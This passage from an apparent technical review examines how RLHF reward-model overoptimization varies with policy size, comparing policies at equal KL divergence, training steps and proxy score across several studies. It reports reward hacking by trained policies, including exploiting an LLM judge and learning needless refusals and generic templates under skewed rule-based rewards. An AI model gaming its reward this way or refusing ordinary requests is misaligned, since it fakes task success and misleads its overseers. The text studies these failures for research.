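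This explanation is incomplete. The same factor can have very different effects on two policies if one is more likely to write the responses that the proxy overrates, so Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee a common peak. The formula also describes the best policy for a given KL coefficient, whereas the policy-size runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues justify applying it to those runs with their separate finding that changing the penalty is equivalent to stopping training earlier or later.

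### Parallel lines from 13M to 52B parameters

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied a much wider range of sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Anthropic paper that derived the square-root law from small policy changes. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, using one as the proxy during policy training and the other as a check. In one set of runs, they trained seven policies, from 13M to 52B parameters, against the same 52B proxy. In another, each policy had a proxy of its own size.

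For much of training, the reward was roughly linear in d. When all the policies used the same reward models for training and evaluation, larger policies started with a higher reward, but each additional unit of d added a similar amount at every size.

The smaller policies were harder to train, and Bai and colleagues cut some runs short when they became unstable. They think the difficulty arose because 52B models had written nearly all the responses in the reward models' training data, so the small policies' responses were quite unlike that data. They also limited responses to 32 tokens in these experiments, which keeps differences in length from distorting the KL comparison much but makes the responses far shorter than an ordinary assistant's.

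Bai and colleagues suggested that parallel lines could be used to predict the result of a large training run from a small one:

predicted large reward at d = large reward at 0 + (small reward at d − small reward at 0)

Suppose the small policy's score rises from 0.2 to 1.7 by d = 3, and the large policy starts at 0.9. The prediction for the large policy at d = 3 is then 2.4. The developers only need to train the small policy and score some responses from the untrained large one.

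Bai and colleagues presented this as a conjecture that depends on the lines being parallel. The method also requires estimating the d that the large run will reach, and it predicts the reward model's score rather than human judgments. If the larger policy gains less, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the prediction will be too high.

Human ratings offer some support for similar gains across sizes. Crowdworkers compared Bai and colleagues' models before and after RLHF, and the two sets of ratings, plotted against model size, also formed roughly parallel lines. However, they compared finished policies rather than checkpoints at equal KL.

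### Are parallel lines compatible with a smaller gold gain?

The gain in gold reward equals the gain in proxy score minus the growth in the proxy-gold gap. If two policies' proxy scores rise equally and their gaps grow equally, they must gain the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues found nearly equal gaps but a smaller gold gain for the larger policy. If they compared the gaps at equal KL, the larger policy's proxy score must also have risen less.

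In the earlier example, the proxy gains were 1.2 and 1.0, so the larger policy's average slope was one sixth lower, and the two lines could still be called roughly parallel. However, Bai and colleagues' largest policy was 4,000 times the size of their smallest, or slightly more than five fivefold increases. If each increase reduced the slope by a sixth, the largest policy's slope would be less than 40% of the smallest's, and the lines would clearly not be parallel. Either the reduction does not compound like this, or the two setups differ in a way that affects the slopes.

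The initial policies are one possible reason. Gao and colleagues started from models that had already learned from human demonstrations, so their larger policy may have had little left to improve. Bai and colleagues started from models that had only learned to respond as if a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present, so even their largest policy may have had much left to improve.

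The size of the proxy is another possible explanation. A 52B reward model may still distinguish between a large policy's good answers when a 12M one gives them all similar scores. However, Gao and colleagues saw similar results with their 3B proxy, which weakens this explanation.

Parallel proxy lines do not imply that the gold reward peaks at the same KL either, because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold reward peaks. The closest thing to a gold measure in Bai and colleagues' experiment is the second reward model, whose scores agreed with the proxy's early in training but later fell below them at every policy size. They warn that two reward models trained on halves of the same dataset may make the same mistakes, so the disagreement between them may understate overoptimization.

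### Why equal KL coefficients do not give equal KL

It is tempting to use the same KL coefficient for both sizes and treat this as a match on KL. The formula for the best policy explains why the divergences can still differ. It is the exponential reweighting that reaches the square-root limit, with t = 1/β, so for a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ it gives

KL = σ²/(2β²) and reward gain = σ²/β

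With β = 0.25, a policy with σ = 1 ends at 8 nats and gains 4.0, while one with σ = 0.6 ends at 2.88 nats and gains 1.44. The developers would have to lower β to 0.15 for the second policy to reach 8 nats.

These figures apply only if training continues until the policy stops changing, and many runs end before then. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, for which the formula gives a final KL divergence of 500,000 nats when σ = 1, but theirs was typically below 100. At that level the penalty subtracts less than 0.1 from the reward, and they suspected it might be unnecessary. In runs like these, the learning rate and the number of steps affect the final KL far more than the coefficient does.

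Gao and colleagues tested the effect of the KL penalty coefficient with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B proxy. With stronger penalties, the KL divergence leveled off during training, and so did the gold reward. But at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same regardless of the penalty. The penalty therefore affected gold reward the way early stopping does, by determining how far the policy moved along the curve.

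If this is true in general, researchers can compare the gold rewards of two penalized policies at equal KL even if their penalty coefficients differ. The same is not true of the gap between proxy and gold reward, because the penalty widens that gap at a given KL.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the training settings. They also note that PPO's limit on each update slows the drift from the initial policy, and that this indirect restraint appeared to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why.

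*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the conflicting claim that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, although training may need more steps to reach that KL. In any setup where this holds, changing the penalty coefficient changes the curve, so policies trained with different coefficients are not comparable even at equal KL. A cautious design would use the same coefficient at both sizes, save checkpoints throughout training, and compare those with equal KL.

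### Similar KL, different outcomes under maximum-entropy training

More recent evidence makes it doubtful that one KL budget is safe for every size. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia policies of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared ordinary KL-penalized training with maximum-entropy training, which replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses. The maximum-entropy version rewards each response y with

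r(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

where |y| is the response's length and β is now the weight on the entropy bonus. The initial policy does not appear in this expression. If the policy drifts, a KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus has no such effect, and may even encourage further drift by paying more for responses that have become less likely.

The outcomes depended on both policy size and learning rate:

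| Policy size | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Maximum entropy, 10⁻⁶ | Maximum entropy, 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable |
| 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable |

The 2.8B policy still overoptimized when the researchers halved the lower learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁸. Training failed at all six entropy weights, and none of the resulting policies beat the initial policy's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Yet their KL divergences were similar in magnitude to those of the 1B and 6.9B policies, which did not collapse. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the safe KL budget depends on the model.

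Only the middle size failed, which does not suggest a trend with scale. Each configuration had a single run, and the researchers say they cannot fully separate the pattern from random variation. One unlucky run is an implausible explanation, because the middle size failed consistently across entropy weights. But the reward models were initialized from the fine-tuned language models, so each policy size probably had its own reward model. If the 2.8B reward model happened to be easier to exploit, that could explain the result without any effect of policy size.

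The experiment also provides little evidence about the KL at which ordinary RLHF would begin to overoptimize at each model size, because the KL-penalized policies remained stable at all three. The 6.9B policy reached only a small KL. The entropy bonus can also cause drift unrelated to the reward, so the same KL may reflect a different kind of change under maximum-entropy training than under PPO. The study does show that KL alone is not enough to establish that a policy is safe from overoptimization.

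### A common per-token threshold in later fine-tuning

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a more regular pattern across sizes, but in a different kind of training. They used reinforcement learning to train a Mistral model and Qwen2.5 models of 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B parameters to refuse harmful requests while staying helpful. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, and measured how much of the earlier training's effect remained.

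The researchers varied the learning rate, trained for one or two passes through the data, and updated either all the parameters or a small set of added ones. The safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as per-token KL divergence grew. At around 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness had nearly collapsed in all the models. Larger models lost less reward before that point.

A further experiment with Mistral covered 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate, training length and fine-tuning method. Most runs ended with a KL divergence between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness again collapsed beyond 0.3. So the threshold does not seem to depend much on the details of fine-tuning, at least for that model.

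Using 0.3 nats per token as a KL budget for RLHF would be a mistake. For a 200-token response, it corresponds to about 60 nats, far above the roughly 10 nats at which OpenAI saw the true objective begin to fall in tasks such as summarization. Sabbaghi and colleagues also measured KL from the safety-trained model rather than from the model before preference training. Most importantly, the math fine-tuning did not optimize a proxy reward that the models could exploit. The models were forgetting earlier behavior while learning something else, so there was no initial rise in reward.

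The study is still relevant to comparisons of policy size because RLHF can also cause forgetting. If a large policy forgets less than a small one at a given KL, its gold reward may fall more slowly even when both exploit the proxy equally. Gold reward alone cannot separate the two effects. Recording the proxy score as well can help, because forgetting lowers both scores if the proxy detects it, while exploitation raises the proxy score without a matching rise in gold reward.

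## Comparing sizes at equal training steps

Developers set the number of training steps directly, so they know it exactly without an estimator and don't have to decide whether to average per token or per response. Comparing at equal steps also suits a team that reuses a small model's recipe on a large one. If the small policy was at its best after 300 steps, the team wants to know whether the large policy will still be improving at step 300 or already getting worse.

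If two policies differ in gold reward at step 300, one may be more prone to overoptimization, or it may only be further along the same curve.

### Steps, samples and compute

A training step has no standard size. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's family of open language models, each PPO step used 512 responses and updated the model eight times. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment, each step used 192 prompts, with two responses per prompt, and at most three updates. After 130 steps, a Llama 2 policy had therefore learned from about 67,000 responses in 1,040 updates, while a story-writing policy had written about 50,000 responses and been updated at most 390 times.

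Even within one study, policies of the same size trained for the same number of steps can differ in how many samples they use and how much optimization they undergo. Hou and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt from 1 to 16 and enlarged the batches in proportion, so that every run made the same number of updates. With 16 responses per prompt, each update used 2,048 responses instead of 128. The reward-model score rose faster with more responses per prompt, which Hou and colleagues attributed to either the larger batches or more accurate reward estimates. Performance on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, dropped markedly at 16 responses per prompt.

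Filtering can also change how many examples each model size learns from per step. Raychev and colleagues had the judge read each pair of stories in both orders, and their training code discarded the pair if the two verdicts canceled out. If a larger policy writes pairs that are harder to tell apart, it may lose more of them.

At equal training steps, a larger policy uses more compute. The compute needed to generate text and learn from it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so 100 steps of an 8B policy take about as much as 200 steps of a 4B policy, not counting the reward model. With a fixed compute budget, doubling the policy's size therefore cuts the number of steps by about half.

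### How steps translate into KL divergence

The change in gold reward per step is the product of two rates:

change in gold reward per step = (change in gold reward per unit of d) × (change in d per step)

The change in gold reward per training step is the change in gold reward per unit of KL divergence multiplied by the change in KL divergence per step. Whether the gold reward is rising or falling depends only on the policy's position on the curve of gold reward against KL divergence. A policy that moves along the curve faster reaches the peak in fewer steps, and its gold reward then falls by more at each step.

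Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Updates that push the policy in a consistent direction would produce this pattern. The policy's displacement would grow in proportion to the number of steps, and the KL divergence grows with the square of the displacement, at least while the policy is close to where it started. If the updates pointed in random directions, the displacement would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the KL divergence would grow linearly.

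If KL divergence grows quadratically with training steps, d = vs, where s is the number of steps and v is a constant speed. A gold curve that peaks at d* therefore peaks at step d*/v. The table shows two hypothetical policies with the same gold curve in d, using Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula with β = 0.3 and a peak at d = 3. Each step increases d by 0.01 for the small policy and 0.008 for the large one.

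| Step | Small policy: KL | Small policy: gold gain | Large policy: KL | Large policy: gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 nats | 0.63 | 0.6 nats | 0.56 |
| 300 | 9.0 nats | 0.90 | 5.8 nats | 0.88 |
| 600 | 36.0 nats | 0.55 | 23.0 nats | 0.76 |

At step 100, the large policy appears to benefit less from RLHF than the small one. At step 300, the two look almost the same, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak and a 20% difference in speed makes little difference there. At step 600, the large policy seems less prone to overoptimization.

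A plot of gold reward against steps cannot separate speed from fragility. Substituting d = vs into the fitted formula gives

R(s) = s(α′ − β′ log s), where α′ = v(α − β log v) and β′ = vβ

This has the same form as the original curve. Fitting it to a run gives two numbers, α′ and β′, which depend on three unknowns, α, β and v. An early peak could come from a high speed or from a gold curve that turns down at a small d, and only measuring the KL divergence can tell the two causes apart.

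Comparing peak heights avoids this problem. A faster policy reaches its peak earlier, but speed does not change the gold reward at the peak, so it cannot explain why two policies gain different amounts at their peaks.

### What sets the speed

Gao and colleagues had considered that a larger policy might use the same number of steps more efficiently, but their 6B policy had a lower KL divergence than their 1.2B policy at the same step. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy needed more steps to reach its peak. A comparison at equal steps would therefore have made it look slower to overoptimize.

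This finding comes from one pair of sizes and does not obviously generalize. Adam, the optimizer that Gao and colleagues used, rescales each update so that multiplying all the rewards by a constant has almost no effect. The learning rate therefore largely determines how far the parameters move, but the same parameter change may affect the outputs of different models by different amounts. A larger model has more parameters to shift, so one might have guessed that its outputs would change more.

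The learning rate can easily outweigh any effect of model size. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives an extreme example from looped language models, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly. In four reinforcement learning runs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the policies had barely moved from their starting points after 94 to 421 steps, with a KL divergence still around 0.0002. In a successful run on grade-school math, the KL divergence rose from 0.013 over the first 20 steps to 0.084 over the last 20. But all of Çağatan and Akgün's maximum-entropy policies overoptimized at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the learning rate alone is a poor guide to how far a policy will move.

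Batch size matters because averaging over more responses makes each update less noisy. Less of the policy's movement cancels out, so it moves more consistently in the direction that raises the reward-model score. Hou and colleagues found that reward grew faster with more responses per prompt, which fits this explanation.

A KL penalty changes the shape of the KL divergence's growth as well as its speed. In Çağatan and Akgün's well-tuned penalized runs, the KL divergence rose quickly at first and then only slowly. In the maximum-entropy runs at 1B and 6.9B, which had no KL penalty, it grew approximately linearly. The effect of training for too long depends on this shape. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the KL divergence under quadratic growth and doubles it under linear growth, but may change it little if a penalty has already slowed the policy. Late in a strongly penalized run, the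 exact step therefore matters less than the KL coefficient and the spread of rewards, which determine where the KL divergence levels off.

### An 8B policy that peaked early

Raychev and colleagues' experiment is the clearest example of a larger policy declining earlier at equal steps. They trained Qwen3 models with online DPO, in which the policy writes two new responses to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the policy learns from that pair. They used the same nominal settings for every policy size, including a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a DPO coefficient of 0.02. The main runs lasted about 460 steps, roughly one pass through 90,000 prompts, and the researchers evaluated each policy every 10 steps.

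Besides the 4B judge that wrote out its reasoning, the experiments used one that gave only its verdict. Gold quality is an Elo rating calculated from the 32B gold model's head-to-head comparisons. A 302-point lead corresponds to winning about 85% of comparisons.

| Policy size | Gold peak under the reasoning judge | Peak gold rating: verdict-only judge minus reasoning judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
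| 0.6B | Near the end of the run | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | Near the end of the run | +113 (43 to 176) |
| 4B | Around step 320 | +135 (49 to 241) |
| 8B | Around step 130 | +302 (158 to 573) |

Under the reasoning judge, the 8B policy still reached the highest peak gold rating of the four sizes, but it declined earliest. Under the verdict-only judge, the 8B policy did not decline early. It peaked at step 450, compared with step 420 for the 4B policy, and larger policies achieved higher gold ratings across the range of sizes.

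The decline under the reasoning judge looks like overoptimization, at least for the 4B policy. In a separate comparison of judges, the reasoning judge's rating of this policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two ratings are on different scales, so their values can't be compared with each other.

The 8B policy may have declined earlier simply because its KL divergence grew faster. If both policies peaked at the same KL divergence, and the square root of KL divergence (d) grew linearly with steps, then d must have grown about 2.5 times as fast for the 8B policy as for the 4B policy. The 8B policy's KL divergence would then have been about six times as large at any given step. Gao and colleagues saw a difference in the opposite direction, though with a different algorithm and much older models.

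Faster KL growth remains possible, because the KL records that Raychev and colleagues kept are not reliable enough to confirm it or rule it out. Some processing of the figures before export is undocumented, and some of the exported values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. The researchers themselves decline to use the records to estimate a KL budget.

The verdict-only runs are evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. If the learning rate were just too high for an 8B model, the 8B policy should have declined early under both judges, since the other policy settings were the same. Speed could still contribute if the reasoning judge moved the 8B policy away from its starting point unusually fast, or if the verdict-only judge's faults became harmful only at a much higher KL divergence.

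The last column of the table suggests that the larger policies found weaknesses in the reasoning judge that the smallest policy did not find, or could not exploit, within 460 steps. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say that their data do not identify the mechanism. Each configuration was run only once, so the intervals in the table reflect the sampling of comparisons between stories, not variation between training runs.

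The gold measure may also be unreliable, because it is a verdict-only Qwen3 model, like the judge that came out better, and may share some of that judge's mistakes. A much larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from two 4B-policy settings and preferred the story from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge in 42, about half. In one of these settings, 94% of the outputs at the verdict-only run's peak began with the same line. The late peaks under the verdict-only judge could therefore be partly due to the gold model failing to detect the exploitation.

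The contrast between the 4B and 8B policies is much weaker at equal compute. Training the 8B policy for 130 steps took as much policy compute as training the 4B policy for 260 steps, which is only 60 steps before the 4B policy's peak. Matching that compute would have taken about 610 steps for the 1.7B policy and more than 1,700 for the 0.6B policy, well beyond the end of their runs. These figures exclude the judge's compute, which is roughly the same per step at every policy size.

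### Smaller gains for larger policies

Hou and colleagues found that the average gain fell from 4.4% at 9B to 1.9% at 200B. They measured it on three sets of math, programming and science problems, so the gold measure here is the share of correct answers. The gains appear to be in percentage points. With the 32B reward model and four responses per prompt, the 9B policy's average score on the three sets rose from 32.3% to 36.8%.

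The 200B policy might have gained less only because it had fewer errors left to correct. The 9B policy's gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200B policy's gain of 1.9 points would have removed the same share if its average had started at about 71%. If it started at 50%, RLHF removed less than 4% of its errors, and something else must also have contributed to the smaller gain.

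The 200B policy may also not have moved as far from its starting point as smaller policies did. Hou and colleagues published KL curves for two training algorithms, but not for different policy sizes. If the 200B policy's KL divergence grew more slowly, as it did for Gao and colleagues' larger policy, training may have stopped while the policy was still improving. Hou and colleagues found that benchmark scores rose quickly early in training and then leveled off, even as the reward-model score kept climbing. This makes it less likely that many more steps would have helped, but those curves come mainly from 9B policies, and a slower policy could have stopped before its scores leveled off.

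The larger policy may also have exploited the reward model more, and Hou and colleagues suspect inaccurate rewards. But the gain also shrank with policy size when they used a 200B reward model. If the only problem were a large policy exploiting a small reward model, the larger reward model should have removed much of this pattern. Comparing scores only before and after training also cannot show whether the gold reward peaked and then fell in between.

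The way Hou and colleagues rescaled rewards could also explain the larger policies' smaller gains, though they did not test this. For each prompt, they subtracted the average reward of the sampled responses and divided by the standard deviation. If a large policy's responses to an easy prompt are all about equally good, most of the remaining differences in score may be errors by the reward model, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies them. The larger policy would then receive updates of normal size that contain less useful information, so it would gain less even without any special skill at exploiting the reward model.

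Limited headroom is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions, and it fits Gao and colleagues' finding that their larger policy gained less gold score at equal KL divergence. But without KL curves and proxy scores for each size, we cannot tell from Hou and colleagues' result how much of the drop is due to limited headroom.

### Hacking that became rarer with size

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite of the early peak that Raychev and colleagues found. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models of 2B to 32B parameters to answer questions about images and refuse dangerous requests. The rewards came from simple written rules, not a learned reward model.

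The outcome-only reward depended mainly on whether the model refused. Refusing a dangerous request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless request earned 1.5 points and refusing it lost 1.5. This imbalance encouraged too much refusal. A second, answer-aware reward also gave credit for using the words of a reference answer. A 235B model then judged whether each response showed reward hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic template.

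| Policy size | Hacking rate, outcome-only reward | Hacking rate, answer-aware reward | Responses worse than before RL, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

Hacking became less common at larger sizes under both rewards, but it did not disappear. The test set had 320 questions, so the difference between 19.1% and 18.3% is about three responses. Nearly all the improvement under the outcome-only reward came between 2B and 8B.

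The loss in response quality also declined less with model size than the hacking rate did. On a scale from 0 to 10, training with the outcome-only reward lowered average response quality by 0.98 points for the 2B policy and 0.64 points for the 32B policy. The 32B policy gave a worse response after training than before on 54.9% of the questions. The hacking rate includes every response the judge considers hacking, even failures that were present before reinforcement learning, so part of its decline may reflect better initial policies.

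Yao and colleagues used the same learning rate, KL coefficient and number of passes through the data at all sizes. They did not report the KL divergence that each policy reached, so the larger policies may have been less prone to the shortcut, or they may just not have moved as far towards it. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters. Only the 2B policy went through supervised fine-tuning at reduced numerical precision, which could have put it at a disadvantage from the start.

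In a stress test by the same team, the effect of model size depended on the algorithm. The team gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and a negative score for most other responses. All three algorithms they compared score a response relative to others for the same prompt. Across the sizes tested, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and at 67–68% with RLOO. With DAPO, a GRPO variant that limits updates differently, it fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B.

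At 2B, RLOO increased the reward fastest and GRPO slowest, and GRPO also had the least hacking. This is consistent with the algorithms moving policies along a similar path at different speeds. Yao and colleagues similarly attribute GRPO's robustness to its weaker response to extreme rewards, which slows both learning and exploitation.

Differences between the shortcuts may explain why larger policies did better here and worse with Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge. Refusing everything is easy for a model of any size, but writing a story that misleads a judge that reasons about it may take more skill, which a larger policy would have. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of reward with the same policies and training algorithm.

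### Settings that change with size

The main difficulty with comparing sizes at equal steps is that the best training settings may differ between them. If the best learning rate falls as policies grow, a rate tuned on a small model will be too high for a large one, and the large one will seem more prone to overoptimization. Researchers can remove this bias by retuning the settings for each size, but then the comparison no longer shows what will happen if a developer reuses the small model's settings on a larger one.

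For Llama 2, Meta used the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for models of 7B to 70B parameters, but set the KL coefficient to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. Meta also rescaled the reward scores to a standard spread, so the two coefficients are roughly comparable. If training ran until the policy stopped changing, halving the coefficient would quadruple the final KL divergence.

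The actual effect was probably much smaller, since both coefficients, like Bai and colleagues', are too small to limit a policy's divergence much before a typical run ends. At a divergence of 20 nats, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.2 with the larger coefficient and 0.1 with the smaller one. Even so, the larger Llama 2 models had a weaker penalty, so comparing them with the smaller ones at step 200 would mix the effect of size with the effect of the coefficient.

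Meta also didn't fix the number of steps. It trained each model for 200 to 400 steps, using evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. The models had also been trained differently before PPO. In the preceding stage, a reward model selected the best candidate responses for further fine-tuning, and only the 70B model generated its own candidates. The smaller models learned from the 70B model's selected responses. Counting PPO steps therefore leaves out some earlier optimization against reward models, which differed between the 70B model and the rest.

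The best KL coefficient can also depend on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues found that with a 13B reward model, overall performance fell sharply as they lowered the coefficient. With a 70B reward model, they could use lower coefficients and got better performance with them. If a team enlarges the policy and the reward model together, the best coefficient may fall because of the reward model, even if policy size makes no difference.

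Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings with KL penalty coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings with both 0 and 2. This may be because a penalty works like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found. In a run of fixed length, a coefficient of 0 may let the policy go well past the point where human ratings peak, while a coefficient of 2 may keep it far short of that point. A coefficient that suits a fast-moving policy could be too strong for one that moves more slowly over the same number of steps.

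Raychev and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they varied the DPO coefficient for a single policy size. With the verdict-only judge, the peak gold rating within roughly 260 steps rose from 357 at a coefficient of 0.1 to 1,122 at 0.002. This 765-point gap is more than twice any difference between judges in their table of policy sizes. They used a coefficient of 0.02 for all those sizes, which may have suited some better than others.

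None of these experiments tuned the learning rate separately for each policy size and then compared the gold curves. An early decline at equal steps therefore shows only that a larger policy fails sooner with a particular recipe, not that it would with settings chosen for it. The result is still useful to anyone planning to reuse that recipe.

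## Comparing sizes at equal reward-model score

Training aims to raise a policy's proxy score, so the score is a natural measure of how much the policy has been optimized. Developers already log it, and using it doesn't require estimating KL divergence. But comparing policies at equal score requires a separate reward model, which direct preference methods such as DPO don't use.

### Gold reward plotted against proxy score

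The best evidence for matching models by reward-model score comes from Gao and colleagues' comparison of PPO and best-of-n sampling. The two methods' gold-score curves look much more alike when plotted against proxy score than against KL divergence.

PPO and best-of-n still differed. Early on, PPO needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold reward, so its proxy-gold gap was larger. Later, its gold reward peaked higher. So a comparison at a low proxy score favors best-of-n, while one near the peaks can favor PPO. For readability, the plot shows PPO's curves only up to a proxy score of 1.6, which leaves out the last part of those runs.

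Comparing policies at equal proxy score also corrects for differences in training speed, since a slower policy reaches the same score later, but it doesn't correct for differences in the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but left the gold reward unchanged. At equal proxy score, a penalized policy therefore has a lower KL than an unpenalized one. Its gold reward will be lower if both policies are still short of the gold-reward peak and higher if both are past it.

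The relationship between the two scores holds for averages over many prompts, not for single answers. Gao and colleagues list the answers that a 12M proxy scored highest for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The top answer from 10 samples was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The top answer from 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.897 and a gold score of −0.34. The top answer from 3,000 was about a bore hole, with a proxy score of 0.900 and a gold score of 0.27. The last two answers have almost the same proxy score, but their gold scores differ by about 0.6.

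### Setting a common zero and scale

Reward models learn only from differences between scores, so more data cannot fix the scores' absolute level. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the standard kind of reward model recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. This constant is harmless in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every response correctly, so best-of-n sampling against it cannot lower quality. However, the constant does change the proxy-gold gap.

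The constant can also differ between prompts, because the training loss only compares responses to the same prompt. These constants cancel if researchers score both policies with the same reward model on the same prompts.

After their experiments, Gao and colleagues shifted the reward scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. They also multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that its predictions on held-out pairs matched the gold model's confidence as closely as possible. The proxies needed this rescaling because the synthetic labels always marked the response with the higher gold reward as the winner, even when the two were nearly tied, so training did not calibrate the proxies' confidence.

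*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, builds both corrections into its measure of the gap:

gap = (rise in proxy score) − α × (rise in true reward)

The factor α converts between the proxy-score and true-reward scales. It is the slope of proxy score against true reward over the first 10% of training, when the two supposedly rise proportionally. If a policy exploits the reward model from the start, this calibration hides it. Suppose that early on, a small policy gains 0.1 in proxy score for every 0.1 in true reward, while a large one gains 0.2 in proxy score for the same increase in true reward. Fitting α separately gives 1 for the small policy and 2 for the large one, so neither appears to have a gap between proxy score and true reward. Two sizes that share a reward model should therefore share one value of α.

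The same paper also tracks the correlation between the two scores over a moving window of training. The correlation doesn't depend on either score's zero point or scale. It stays near 1 while the scores rise together and drops toward 0 or below when they stop moving together, but it doesn't measure how much quality the policy has lost.

If each policy trains against its own reward model, as in one set of Bai and colleagues' runs, the raw scores aren't directly comparable. Researchers could score a shared set of responses with both models to align their zeros and scales. However, two models that score ordinary responses similarly may still score the unusual ones that appear late in training differently. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) raises the related concern that averages can miss differences among the highest-scoring responses, where they affect training most. It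 therefore standardizes the reward functions and compares whole distributions of scores.

Elo ratings have the same limitation, because Raychev and colleagues' proxy and gold ratings are on separate scales. Researchers can still match two policies by proxy rating and then compare their gold ratings.

### Equal score or equal gain

Larger policies usually start with a higher score, so matching policies by score is different from matching them by gain in score. If a small policy starts at 0 and a large one at 1, then when both score 2, the small policy has gained 2 and the large one has gained only 1. If both gain 2 instead, the large policy scores 3 and the small one 2. Gao and colleagues plotted their PPO runs at two policy sizes, once with the difference in starting scores and once with every run starting from zero.

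A simple model shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent noise that averages zero, and that both are normally distributed over the initial policy's responses. Let m be the initial policy's mean gold reward, V the variance of the gold reward and N the variance of the noise. Among responses with proxy score s,

expected gold reward = m + (s − m) · V/(V + N)

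Selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happened to raise the score, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the same reasoning to whole policies and concludes that, once the scores are normalized, a policy's expected gold reward is a fixed fraction of its expected proxy score.

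At a proxy score of 2, the expected gold reward is 1.0 for the small policy (m = 0) and 1.5 for the large one (m = 1). The gap between proxy score and gold reward is therefore 1.0 for the small policy but only 0.5 for the large one, although the reward model is equally noisy for both. The large policy has a smaller gap because it needed less optimization to reach the same score. For normally distributed scores, the smallest KL divergence needed to reach this score is 1 nat for the small policy and 0.25 nats for the large one.

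At an equal gain of 2, both gaps are 1.0, which correctly reflects the equal noise. But matching on reward-model score also fails if the large policy's responses vary less in quality, as in the last row of the table, even though the noise variance is 1 in every row.

| Initial policy | Gold at score 2 | Gap at score 2 | Gold after gain of 2 | Gap after gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: mean 0, variance 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
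| Large: mean 1, variance 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Large and more consistent: mean 1, variance 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

The consistent large policy has a smaller gap than the small policy at equal score but a larger gap at equal gain. Gao and colleagues found nearly equal gaps at 1.2B and 6B, but those gaps might also differ if the policies were matched on another quantity.

Comparing at equal score suits a developer who must choose between two finished policies with the same score. To measure how much of the improvement during training is real, it is better to compare policies at equal gain in score. An equal-score comparison may be impossible, since a large policy can start above the highest score a small one reaches.

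### Why this model cannot produce a peak

In the formula above, V/(V + N) is always positive, so expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy score. The model accounts for gold reward falling short of the proxy score, which Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart, but not for gold reward declining. Their gold curves did decline, so they concluded that either the noise violates the model's assumptions or the proxy fails in some other way.

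They think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that held in the reward model's training data stops holding for more extreme responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping.

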